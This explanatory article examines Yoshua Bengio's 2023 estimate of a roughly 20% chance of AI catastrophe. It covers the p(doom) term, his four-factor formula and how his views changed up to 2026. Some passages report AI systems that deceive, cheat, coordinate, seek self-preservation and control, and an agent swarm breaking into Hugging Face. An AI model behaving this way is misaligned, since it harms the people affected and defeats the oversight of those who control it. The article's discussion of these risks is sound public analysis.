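# Yoshua Bengio's estimate of about 20% probability of catastrophic AI outcomes

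## What Bengio said in 2023 and how the figure is listed

In July 2023 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio spoke to *Background Briefing*, an Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) programme, about the danger AI might pose to humanity. "I got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic," he said. More than three years later, public lists of such estimates still include the remark, shortened to "20%".

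*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a longer excerpt from the interview. Bengio told the programme that nobody knew how much time remained before AI became really dangerous. He said he had been asking people for some weeks for arguments that would convince him not to worry, because he would be much happier if they succeeded, but nobody had so far.

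Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data and underlies today's AI systems. A 2023 profile in TIME traces modern language models to his 2003 work, which showed that a neural network could learn the patterns of human language by predicting the next word. In 2014 he and Ian Goodfellow worked out how to train two networks against each other, one generating content and the other judging it. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and the press often calls the three the "godfathers of AI". He also founded Mila, a large academic institute for deep learning in Montreal.

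The interview came eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached 100 million monthly users within two months, according to Mannie (2023) in Global News. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, and Bengio signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Hinton left Google at the start of May and began to warn of the risks. On 30 May both men signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, which states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio told TIME that his reaction to ChatGPT had been "visceral" and that he had needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI could surpass people, which places the 20% estimate in the first months after that adjustment.

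Reporters quoted Bengio often in those months, but not always accurately. On 31 May 2023, the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio replied in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had never said so to the BBC or anyone else, but Wikipedia's biography of him still repeats the word. The 20% figure is somewhat better supported, because the ABC quoted a whole sentence from Bengio, including his hesitant phrasing.

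### The term p(doom)

The ABC presented the number as Bengio's "p(doom)", an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. The notation imitates probability theory, where P(X) is the probability of an event X. But people who state a p(doom) differ over what counts as doom, what period the estimate covers, and whether it assumes that someone builds very powerful AI.

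The term "p(doom)" probably goes back to May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning under uncertainty. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that frightening others might be good marketing. For more than a decade, the term was used mostly by LessWrong's readers and AI researchers. Journalists took it up after the release of GPT-4. On 12 July 2023 *Fast Company* offered to show its readers how to calculate their own score, and a few days later the ABC published Bengio's figure under a headline that began "It started as a dark in-joke". By December the *New York Times* was writing about Silicon Valley's "grim new A.I. metric".

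A second, much larger wave of attention came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and people were shocked largely to learn that researchers routinely discuss such odds. By late October, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) had called the term "suddenly mainstream".

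The term p(doom) still has no settled meaning, despite its wider use. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines it only as the probability of human extinction. She quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but, a few lines later, restates his estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the period by more than half. Hubinger's post was only about a week old at the time, and Bengio's remark, retold for three years, has had much longer to be distorted.

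### Two lists, one number

Much of that retelling happens through lists. Ronacher (2026) writes in *P(doom)* that the September posts led him to Wikipedia's page on the term, where he read that the "apparent probability of something bad happening" was 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Someone who only glances at such a table can learn little more about the outcome than that it is bad.

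The other well-known collection is PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, and the page ends with an invitation to join. The list ranks people from the highest estimate to the lowest and includes familiar dangers for comparison, such as a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping and a shark attack. Bengio appears a little above one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a one-in-six chance.

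PauseAI defines p(doom) as the probability of "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" from AI. It says people most often mean AI taking over from humanity, but its examples also include a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, a cyberattack that brings down society, and a nuclear war caused by AI. It warns that contributors use different definitions and often don't state a time horizon. Wikipedia's description is "existentially catastrophic outcomes", with a note that the exact outcomes differ between predictions. In December 2026, Wikipedia's table still listed Bengio at 20%, dated 15 July 2023, with a footnote quoting the ABC.

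Both pages give readers fair warnings, but these are general, and a reader who wants to know what this particular 20% means has to look further. For example, Wikipedia lists Bengio's estimate as a flat 20%, though he said "around, like, 20 per cent". Its editors do mark some other entries as approximate, including those for Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission (about 15%), and Elon Musk (about 10–20%).

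Only Wikipedia's footnote gives the inputs to Bengio's figure, which are a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. PauseAI adds short notes to several entries, but Bengio's reads only "one of three godfathers of AI", and readers must click the percentage to reach a source. Without the inputs, readers can't tell that the figure depends partly on a guess about how soon human-level AI will arrive. Someone who shares Bengio's view of the danger but expects a different timeline could reach a different figure.

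The wording of the outcome matters more. In 2023, Bengio used "catastrophic" to cover both the death of a large fraction of humanity and severe damage to human rights and democracy. PauseAI's "very bad outcomes" could include at least part of that range. Wikipedia's "existentially catastrophic" suggests extinction or something close to it, and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* likewise introduces p(doom) as the probability of "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes". Because extinction is only one of the outcomes Bengio included, his probability for extinction alone could not have exceeded 20% and may have been much lower, but the quotation gives no separate figure for it.

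PauseAI also gives no date for Bengio's entry, which makes a remark from 2023 look like a current opinion. People change their estimates. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier.

Wikipedia's table calls Bengio "director of the Mila institute", which was accurate when he spoke in 2023 but is now out of date. The *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July, lists him as Mila's "Founder and Scientific Director". He later became founder and scientific advisor, the title Mila uses in its profile of him, and Laurent Charlin became acting scientific director. Mila (2025) announced in September of that year that Hugo Larochelle was taking over from Charlin. Bengio is now also co-chair and scientific director of LawZero, the non-profit he founded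 in Montreal in 2025 to develop safer AI.

The research group AI Impacts keeps a more detailed list, with the outcome, any time limit and the source beside each number. It includes two estimates that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in 2020. He gave 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) by 2120, and 20% for humanity failing to survive in charge of its own future if someone creates something more intelligent than us this century. The estimates are compatible because only the second assumes that such a system exists. Wikipedia has one entry for Ord, 10%, dated October 2023.

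The short versions are repeated more widely than the long ones, including in research papers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, cites the Wikipedia and PauseAI pages for its range of individual estimates, though it notes that definitions of doom vary. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* also notes this. It groups people by their reasons for worry and advises care with direct comparisons.

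### Bengio's figure beside others

With that caution in mind, here are a few of the estimates that most often appear next to Bengio's.

| Who | Figure | When | Outcome and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | around 20% | July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Hinton | 10–20%, or over 50% before allowing for other people's views | June 2024 | "the existential threat"; no period |
| LeCun | under 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity; no period |
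| Researchers who answered Grace and colleagues | mean 14.4%, median 5% | autumn 2023 | extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within 100 years |
| Hubinger | over 10% | September 2026 | death of all humans within a decade |

The three Turing laureates know the technology about as well as anyone, yet they disagree widely. Bengio's number is at least 2,000 times LeCun's, and differing definitions alone can't explain a gap that large. LeCun has lately preferred comparisons to percentages. Scribner reports that he considers any guess a wild one and thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

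Hinton's 10–20% is a different kind of number from Bengio's, although the two are close. In 2024 Hinton explained that he personally thought the risk was above 50%, but gave 10–20% to account for the opinions of people who thought it lower. He was still giving that range in August 2026, when he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Two months later he told the *Guardian* that he was not making a prediction. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) that he meant the number to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and that he remarked that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

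The best comparison between Bengio and his colleagues comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. All had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The familiar mean of 14.4% and median of 5% come from the 655 respondents who saw the question with the 100-year limit. A minority with much higher answers pulled the mean above the median. Bengio's 20% was four times the median, but it was not an extreme estimate. On a related question, about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, one respondent in ten put at least 25% on outcomes as bad as extinction. Bengio was also estimating the chance of a broader set of outcomes than the survey asked about, which by itself would make his number higher.

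Only 15% of the people contacted took part in the survey, and the answers varied with the wording. When the team asked 1,321 respondents about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", with no time limit, the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. The team asked another 661 only about cases in which people could not control advanced AI. That is a narrower event, so its probability should be no higher, but the mean was 19.4% and the median 10%. Different people answered each version, so some of the difference may be due to chance, but Grace and colleagues treat such framing effects as evidence that even averaged answers are not an accurate guide.

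Who answers matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a slightly altered version of the first question from the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, so Bengio's 20% would have been optimistic in that group. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk and answered more than two years after the survey, so the result does not measure expert opinion.

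## How the 20% can be calculated and what it covers

On 24 June 2023, three weeks before the ABC published the estimate, Bengio (2023) described a way to make such an estimate in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He suggested that people ask themselves about a chain of better-defined events that might end in catastrophe, instead of trying to predict the catastrophe directly. The post opens with a poll for experts in AI and policy, followed by a long dialogue between a sceptic and someone who is worried. At the end, Bengio asks readers to take the poll again.

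### The poll and its formula

Respondents give a probability for each of four statements:

- **A.** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- **B.** If A is true, someone will intentionally instruct such a system to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- **C.** If A is true, someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
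- **D.** Even if A happens, and then B or C, existing defensive measures will protect us from catastrophe.

All four assume "no structural and relevant regulatory change in our society". Bengio uses "superhuman" to mean that the AI outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, though not necessarily all of them. B describes misuse and C describes loss of control, which can happen without ill will from anyone. The probabilities of B, C and D are conditional, meaning that each is the probability of one event if another has happened.

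Bengio then combines the answers:

P(catastrophe) = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

PA is the chance that the technology arrives in time. In the middle factor, (1 − PB) is the chance that nobody misuses it and (1 − PC) is the chance that nobody lets it loose. Their product is the chance that neither happens, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. If B and C each have a probability of 30%, the middle factor is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The last factor is the chance that the defences fail.

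In the dialogue, Bengio gives his reasons for taking each danger seriously. On B, he argues that it is little comfort that most people are decent, because a few with violent or misguided intentions are enough. On C, he says that self-preservation is a useful step towards almost any other goal, and that programmers had already turned ChatGPT into a goal-seeking agent with a simple wrapper called Auto-GPT. On the defences, he says that societies developed theirs against other humans, and that computer security is designed for one carefully made piece of hostile code at a time, whereas an AI might launch many different pieces at once.

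### Working back from 20%

The two inputs the ABC reported, 50% for human-level AI within a decade and more than 50% for AI or people then turning it against humanity, closely resemble PA and the middle factor. Their product is more than 25%, so something else must have lowered the total to 20%, probably the chance that defences hold. This is an inference, because Bengio doesn't say in the quoted remark how he combined his inputs.

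If he did use the formula, the last two factors must multiply to 40%, since half of 40% is 20%. The chance that defences fail must then be between 40% and 80%, depending on the middle factor.

| PB and PC | Chance of B or C | Chance that defences fail, for a total of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 51% | 78% |
| 50% and 20% | 60% | 67% |
| 50% and 50% | 75% | 53% |
| 80% and 50% | 90% | 44% |

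On this calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 40% once superhuman AI exists, if nobody has changed the rules. The 20% estimate is lower only because Bengio thought the technology might well not arrive within ten years.

His 50% for arrival within ten years roughly fits the rest of the post. Bengio gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence, and the midpoint of that range is ten years if we treat doubling and halving the time as equally likely errors. But the ABC's input concerned human-level AI, while A requires a superhuman system that a midsize company can afford, which is harder. If Bengio's PA was 40%, the other two factors would have to multiply to 50% to give the same 20%.

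In a comment on LessWrong, Bengio corrected a summary that listed his estimate of existential risk as 10–50%. The range was for the probability of superhuman AI, which is an input to the risk calculation. He had obtained it by asking for a show of hands at a workshop of reinforcement learning researchers (who train AI by trial and reward), most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

### What the formula assumes

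The ten-year limit applies only to A. The formula therefore doesn't give the chance of a catastrophe by 2033, because people could learn to build the system in the ninth year and misuse it in the fifteenth. It also leaves out any system that arrives in the eleventh year. Under Bengio's interval, nearly all of the remaining chance fell in the second decade, so extending the deadline to 20 years would raise PA to about 97.5% and, with the other factors unchanged, the total to 39%. Those factors might well change, since ten more years would also give people time to improve their defences.

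The formula's assumption that governments take no relevant action matters just as much, because anyone who expects them to act should arrive at a lower overall probability. The quotation in the lists does not include this condition.

Multiplying (1 − PB) by (1 − PC) also treats misuse and loss of control as independent. In practice they are probably correlated, since distributing dangerous systems carelessly makes both more likely. In the first row of the table, where each has a 30% chance, the middle factor would be 30% and the total about 12% if they always occurred together, or 60% and about 24% if they never did. But the input the ABC reported was already for "AI or humans", so if Bengio estimated that directly, he didn't need to assume independence.

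To combine different people's answers, Bengio recommends multiplying the factors within each person's set of answers, then averaging the products. Suppose one respondent puts each of the three factors at 90% and another puts each at 10%. Their products are 72.9% and 0.1%, which average 36.5%, whereas averaging the factors first and then multiplying gives only 12.5%. Bengio's method is the correct way to get a mean, but a worried minority can dominate it. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading when conditional probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%.

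#### Cutting access a thousandfold

After the formula, Bengio adds that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability "by almost as much". He gives no derivation, but the claim holds if many people have access and each has the same small, independent chance of causing B or C. With N people and an individual chance q, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^N. This is close to N × q when N × q is small, so dividing N by 1,000 divides the risk by about 1,000.

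Restricting access reduces the risk by a somewhat smaller factor when the risk starts high. If a million people have access and the middle factor is 60%, each person's chance is a little under one in a million. Cutting access to a thousand people lowers the middle factor to about 0.09%, roughly a 650-fold reduction, and lowers a total of 20% to about 0.03%.

I̶ndependence is doing most of the work here.

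If the danger lies in a flaw in the system itself, every user has the same flawed system, so a thousand users may be nearly as dangerous as a million. The scenario that most concerned Bengio also involves very few people. Someone finds an algorithmic improvement that produces a sudden jump in intelligence, and the first people to handle it have "something like dynamite in their hands". For that case he wanted trained people with high ethical standards, and a committee to make the important decisions, as with nuclear weapons. Those measures change who has access, so their effect can't be seen in a calculation that assumes everyone is equally risky.

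### Which outcomes count as catastrophic

"Catastrophic" could arguably mean extinction or something near it, as the lists suggest. Bengio introduced his poll as one about catastrophes "due to rogue AIs", the danger people most often connect with extinction. A year later, he still described the FAQ as a follow-up to an earlier post on rogue AIs in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*.

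But Bengio also gave his wider definition in the FAQ, and it includes severe damage to human rights and democracy. Elsewhere in the post he refers to "catastrophes or worse, extinction", which implies that he doesn't treat the two as the same. He kept to this usage after the interview, writing in the *Journal of Democracy* in September 2023 of "a major catastrophe", with nuclear war, the launch of highly potent bioweapons and human extinction as examples. The website *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* quotes that passage and lists Bengio under "Unlikely", its editors' own label.

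The wider reading is better supported, because Bengio had published the definition only three weeks earlier. But if the number came from the poll, it covers a wide range of outcomes only when they result from a fairly narrow range of causes. If disinformation from today's chatbots ruined a democracy, that would be a catastrophe by his definition, yet the formula wouldn't include it because no superhuman AI was involved.

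Some people have given separate figures for different definitions of catastrophe, which shows how much the definition matters. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes two from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. In 2023 he gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that time. Either figure could be listed as his p(doom), though the larger one also includes permanent dystopias and AI takeovers that most people survive.

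Christiano's figures assume that someone has built powerful AI, so his 20% does not agree with Bengio's. The figure to compare with his is the 40% that Bengio's formula gives once A has happened, though that 40% covers a different range of outcomes.

Other forecasts have an even wider gap between the overall risk and the risk of the deadliest outcomes. PauseAI notes that domain experts in one forecasting study put existential risk from AI at 3% and an AI catastrophe at 12%. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* reproduces forecaster Peter Wildeford's list of scenarios, in which AI-related existential risks total 25.2%, with outright extinction making up only 1.2 percentage points. Applying these proportions to Bengio's 20% would give anywhere from about 1% to 9% for the deadliest outcomes. There is no particular reason to think he shared any of these proportions, and the range is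 too wide to estimate his view on extinction.

### Objections

Event D mentions only existing defences, which seems to bias the poll towards disaster. By the time anyone can misuse a superhuman AI, defenders should have strong AI too, and probably more of it. Bengio partly agrees. He thinks a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one, and that AI could improve cybersecurity and help detect pathogens. However, people would first have to learn how to make such systems safe, and a sudden jump by one system could leave the defenders' AIs behind.

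The reply holds if safety is hard or progress comes in jumps. If progress is gradual and safe systems are common, the chance that defences fail could be far below the 40% needed for Bengio's total. With a middle factor of 60% and a 10% chance of failure, the formula gives 3%. A sceptic who accepts his timeline probably has the most room to disagree about the chance of failure.

Another criticism is that a single number doesn't show how much the risk depends on what society does. In a footnote, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* calls the practice defeatist and recommends giving several probabilities, each assuming a different response. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. If everyone mistakes the second view for the first, the pessimism could become self-fulfilling. Bengio's poll partly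 avoids this by stating that it assumes no relevant regulation, but it doesn't include a second estimate that assumes society acts. AI Impacts lists a fuller set of estimates from 2019, when the researcher Adam Gleave put the chance of AI causing a significant risk of harm at 60–70% without safety efforts, 30–40% with median efforts and 10–20% with the best.

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, recommends dropping the term "p(doom)" because its ambiguity leads people to misunderstand each other. In an example from the comments, Alice says 90% and Bob says 5%, although both think loss of control is very likely, because Alice means that humanity loses control and Bob means that everyone dies. King advises naming the exact class of events instead, which Bengio had largely done in the FAQ.

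Wording the estimate more precisely would not supply the evidence needed to calculate it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability from similar past events or from a reliable model of how the world works, and that extinction by AI has neither. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

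This is a serious problem for B, C and D, and the product of three guesses is still a guess. It is less of a problem for A, because researchers can track what AI systems can do and what they cost, and it will be clear after ten years whether A came true. Bengio's answer to the general point is that "uncertain" doesn't mean "unlikely", and that when a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, people should work on clarifying them. That justifies research and precaution, but gives no reason to choose 20% over 5% or 40%.

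In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests showing how much of an estimate is ignorance by replacing the single number with three that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Someone who is 20% certain of catastrophe might be 80% certain that it won't happen, written [0.2, 0.8, 0], or might not know about the remaining 80%, written [0.2, 0, 0.8]. A policymaker would want to know which of these an estimate means. Bengio has repeatedly said that the future is hard to know, which suggests that his third number is large. Lohn also expects people's certainty to be lower than the probability they state, so Bengio's first number might well be under 0.2.

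Splitting the question into defined events is still useful, mainly because it lets people find out where they disagree. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in 2021 with six steps, which AI Impacts lists. He gave 65% to advanced, planning AI systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to make than unsafe but attractive ones. He then gave 65% to some of them seeking power in very damaging ways, 40% to this permanently disempowering humanity, and 95% to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used the same steps and got 77%. Because they used the same steps, they can compare their estimates one by one instead of just disagreeing about the total.

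In his last step, Carlsmith separately considers whether the outcome would be bad enough to count. Bengio's poll has no such step, so two people could give identical answers to all four of his statements even if one imagined the end of humanity and the other the end of democracy.

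## Whether Bengio now sees more or less risk

Bengio gave the 20% estimate shortly after he began to expect superhuman AI much sooner. In the FAQ, he said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his forecast from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. Seven weeks later, he gave the same 5–20 year range for human-level AI, but with 90% confidence instead of 95%, and described his old view as "decades to centuries". The range was probably a rough guess, since it stayed the same while the milestone and the confidence level changed.

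The new timeline could account for nearly all of the 20%. If the earlier range was also a 95% interval, Bengio would have seen less than a 2.5% chance of superhuman AI within ten years. His formula implies a 40% chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, so the total would have been under 1%.

Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, though, he realised that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, probably without any fundamental change in design, only more computing power and more or better training. Bengio had spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning, so he could imagine how someone might soon reach human-level AI.

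He had already read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping AI under human control. He says he understood its argument that such AI would be dangerous, but kept "looking the other way". In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to AI researchers in the publication Transformer, he blames motivated reasoning, saying he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with a podcast about AI risk, that love for his children eventually outweighed his wish to feel good about his work.

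This explains why he ignored them for so long, but it doesn't show the arguments are correct. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast, objected that sceptics similarly dismiss worried people by saying they have read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that people have to answer each other's arguments one by one.

The *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he submitted to a US Senate forum on 6 December, contains no probability of catastrophe. He wrote that all the academic work he knew of pointed to catastrophic outcomes being "a distinct possibility, not a remote one", which is consistent with 5%, 20% or 50%. His timeline in the statement, a few years to a few decades, is wider than the FAQ's, but he presented it as the combined view of the three Turing laureates, including LeCun.

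In 2026, Wiblin told Bengio he had not seen a figure later than the 20% and asked whether it had gone up or down. Bengio replied, "I'd rather stay out of the p(doom) game." That leaves his other statements as evidence of how his view has changed, and some suggest he now sees more risk while others suggest he sees less.

### Signs that his concern has grown

Bengio's warnings have become more urgent, partly because he can now point to things AI systems have done. In his earlier Senate statement, he conceded that there was a limit to how confident anyone could be about dangers that researchers had not reproduced in a lab. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. When the 2026 edition launched, he told Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", but that models had since shown early signs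 of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation.

He also thought AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage the risks. His example was hacking, where language models had gotten better at helping attackers far faster than anyone had gotten better at detecting and blocking such use.

More serious incidents followed. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that can act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio argues in a September post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, that such behaviour could become more severe as AI improves. Training by trial and error produces systems that search for the actions that best achieve the goals their training rewarded, and more capable systems are better at finding those actions. He expects these systems to act more and more like rational goal-seekers, which tend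 to protect themselves and seek control, unless developers change how they train them.

Five days later, the news agency AFP published an interview with him, which RTL Today carried in full as *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). He said the companies have a reason for warning that AI is moving too quickly and that "we're losing control". As with the BBC in 2023, the headline went further than the quotation, because Bengio was describing what the companies said, though he clearly shared much of their concern. He called the destruction of humanity "one extreme" and said that shutting down a banking system would also be very serious.

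Bengio briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. He had also briefed it a year earlier, when he called for much more safety research and substantial government oversight, according to the United Nations summary. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he described the dangers as "real and imminent" and asked that frontier AI, the most advanced systems, require a licence and liability insurance, but he acknowledged that the future was uncertain and debated.

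His most definite statement came at a separate UN forum that month. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he said it was "almost certain" that some AIs would be smart enough to get through our defences if capabilities kept growing and nobody solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. In the reconstruction of his 2023 estimate, the chance that defences fail was between 40% and 80%. Replacing that with nearly 100% would raise the total from 20% to between 25% and 50%. But the new statement has no time limit and applies only if alignment remains unsolved, and Bengio told the same forum that it was solvable.

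Bengio's warnings continued through the autumn. In the open letter, published on 8 October, he asked researchers who truly prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. On 24 November, CBS News published an interview with him under the headline "We're racing towards huge dangers".

It is hard to tell how much these events changed Bengio's estimate. He told AFP that people like him had "been expecting this for a long time". Someone who already expects AI agents to misbehave learns less from an incident than someone who doubted they would, so his estimate may have changed much less than his tone.

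### Signs that his concern has eased

In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier, he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how to fix the problem, according to Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*. His work on Scientist AI, a proposed design that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own, had since made him very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals.

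He continued to issue warnings. Four days after that interview appeared, *Davos 2026* (Sharma, 2026) reported him saying that AI could become a weapon of mass destruction. But his optimism lasted through the summer's incidents. He told the Security Council he was confident that people could create AI that demonstrably remains under their control, and he wrote in the October letter that he had "never been more confident" of being on a path to it.

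There are good reasons to discount this confidence somewhat. It concerns his own research, and he told 80,000 Hours that everyone, "including me", has judgement biased by the wish to feel good about their work. The October letter was also a recruitment appeal, in which he wrote that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people. He also admitted to Goldman that few researchers and organisations focused on catastrophic risk share his view.

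Still, he gave a specific reason for his hope. He told Wiblin that he had spent about eight months turning an intuition into precise mathematical conditions for a safe system. Other researchers can check whether those conditions are realistic.

### Solvable, but perhaps not in time

Bengio can be more worried about what companies are doing and more hopeful about what is possible, because a solution only helps if people use it before they build something dangerous, and he is much less confident that they will. When Transformer asked him early in 2026 whether researchers could solve alignment before AI became transformative, he said, "I really don't know." In October he wrote that he did not believe governments were on track to regulate enough in time.

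Politics gave Bengio some reason for doubt. At the Security Council meeting where he spoke, the United States rejected international controls on AI while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). However, 22 countries led by Norway and Finland had signed a call for mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and work towards international verification. Bengio thinks regulation would be easier if someone demonstrated AI that is both capable and safe, because governments would no longer fear that safety rules would make them lose the AI race.

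Companies may be slow to adopt a new method even without political obstacles. Bengio told Wiblin that they had the money to try his approach, but that competition kept them focused on small improvements to the current one.

A technical advance may change the overall risk very little, as this example with invented numbers (not Bengio's) shows. Suppose that loss of control has a 40% chance of happening without a solution, and that any solution has a 20% chance of being ready and in use in time. If the chance that a solution exists rises from 10% to 70%, the risk falls only from 39.2% to 34.4%. If recent incidents also persuade someone that the danger without a solution is 50%, their p(doom) rises to 43%, even though they are far more optimistic about solving the problem.

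### Loss of control or dictatorship

Bengio has also changed his mind about which catastrophe is most likely. He told 80,000 Hours that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was probably more likely than loss of control. A small group in charge of very powerful AI could use it to watch people, shape public opinion, find and kill opponents, and develop weapons to destroy countries that disagreed with them. He thinks such a regime would be much harder to remove than fascism or Soviet rule, because those governments did not have this technology.

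Bengio had already warned in his Senate statement that even controllable AI could be dangerous in the hands of people seeking economic, political or military dominance. The OECD's *Yoshua Bengio Warns of Uncontrollable AI Dangers* (2024), an AI-generated summary, also lists concentrated power among his concerns. He has since changed the order of his concerns because, he said, he now sees a way to avoid unintended loss of control. Someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could still remove the safeguards.

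The new order does not show whether his estimate of the total risk has gone up or down. Suppose, for illustration, that he once gave 15% to loss of control and 5% to dictatorship, as separate outcomes, for a total of 20%. If he now gave them 5% and 6%, dictatorship would be the likelier catastrophe, and the total would have fallen to 11%. Dictatorship would also be likelier if he gave them 10% and 12%, but the total would have risen to 22%.

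A worldwide dictatorship would also count as a catastrophe by his 2023 definition. Using a superhuman AI to seize power would fall under statement B in his poll, on deliberate misuse. His change of view therefore shifts some of the risk from C to B without adding a risk that the formula left out.

It does change what people should do about the risk. A technical method might stop AI from acting on its own goals, but progress against loss of control could also make dictatorship easier, because a would-be dictator wants AI that reliably follows instructions. Bengio told Fortune that he worried about his own method becoming "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands.

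Bengio proposes a treaty whose members would develop advanced AI only by safe methods, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. Wiblin objected that 10 or 20 governments could work together to oppress everyone else, or that one of them could seize control of the group. Bengio replied that the coalition should ideally begin with democracies that agree on a clear mission, but conceded that there was no guarantee it would work.

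### From an estimate to a threshold

Bengio refused to update his p(doom) because, he said, nobody has the scientific data to calculate one. He said the true number could be small or large, but anything in that range was too high for him. He now argues that even a low probability is unacceptable, instead of estimating what the probability is. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, quotes him telling the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of extinction, or of a lesser catastrophe such as the destruction of our democracies, was "not acceptable". He had argued in the FAQ that people should take even a small probability of catastrophe seriously, so he already held a version of this view when he gave the 20% estimate.

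The argument relies on the precautionary principle. Bengio thinks people should take precautions when an action could lead to something terrible, even if nobody knows whether the chance is 0.1%, 1% or 90%. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, his 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, he treats the disagreement among experts as a sign of great uncertainty, which he considers reason enough to do more research.

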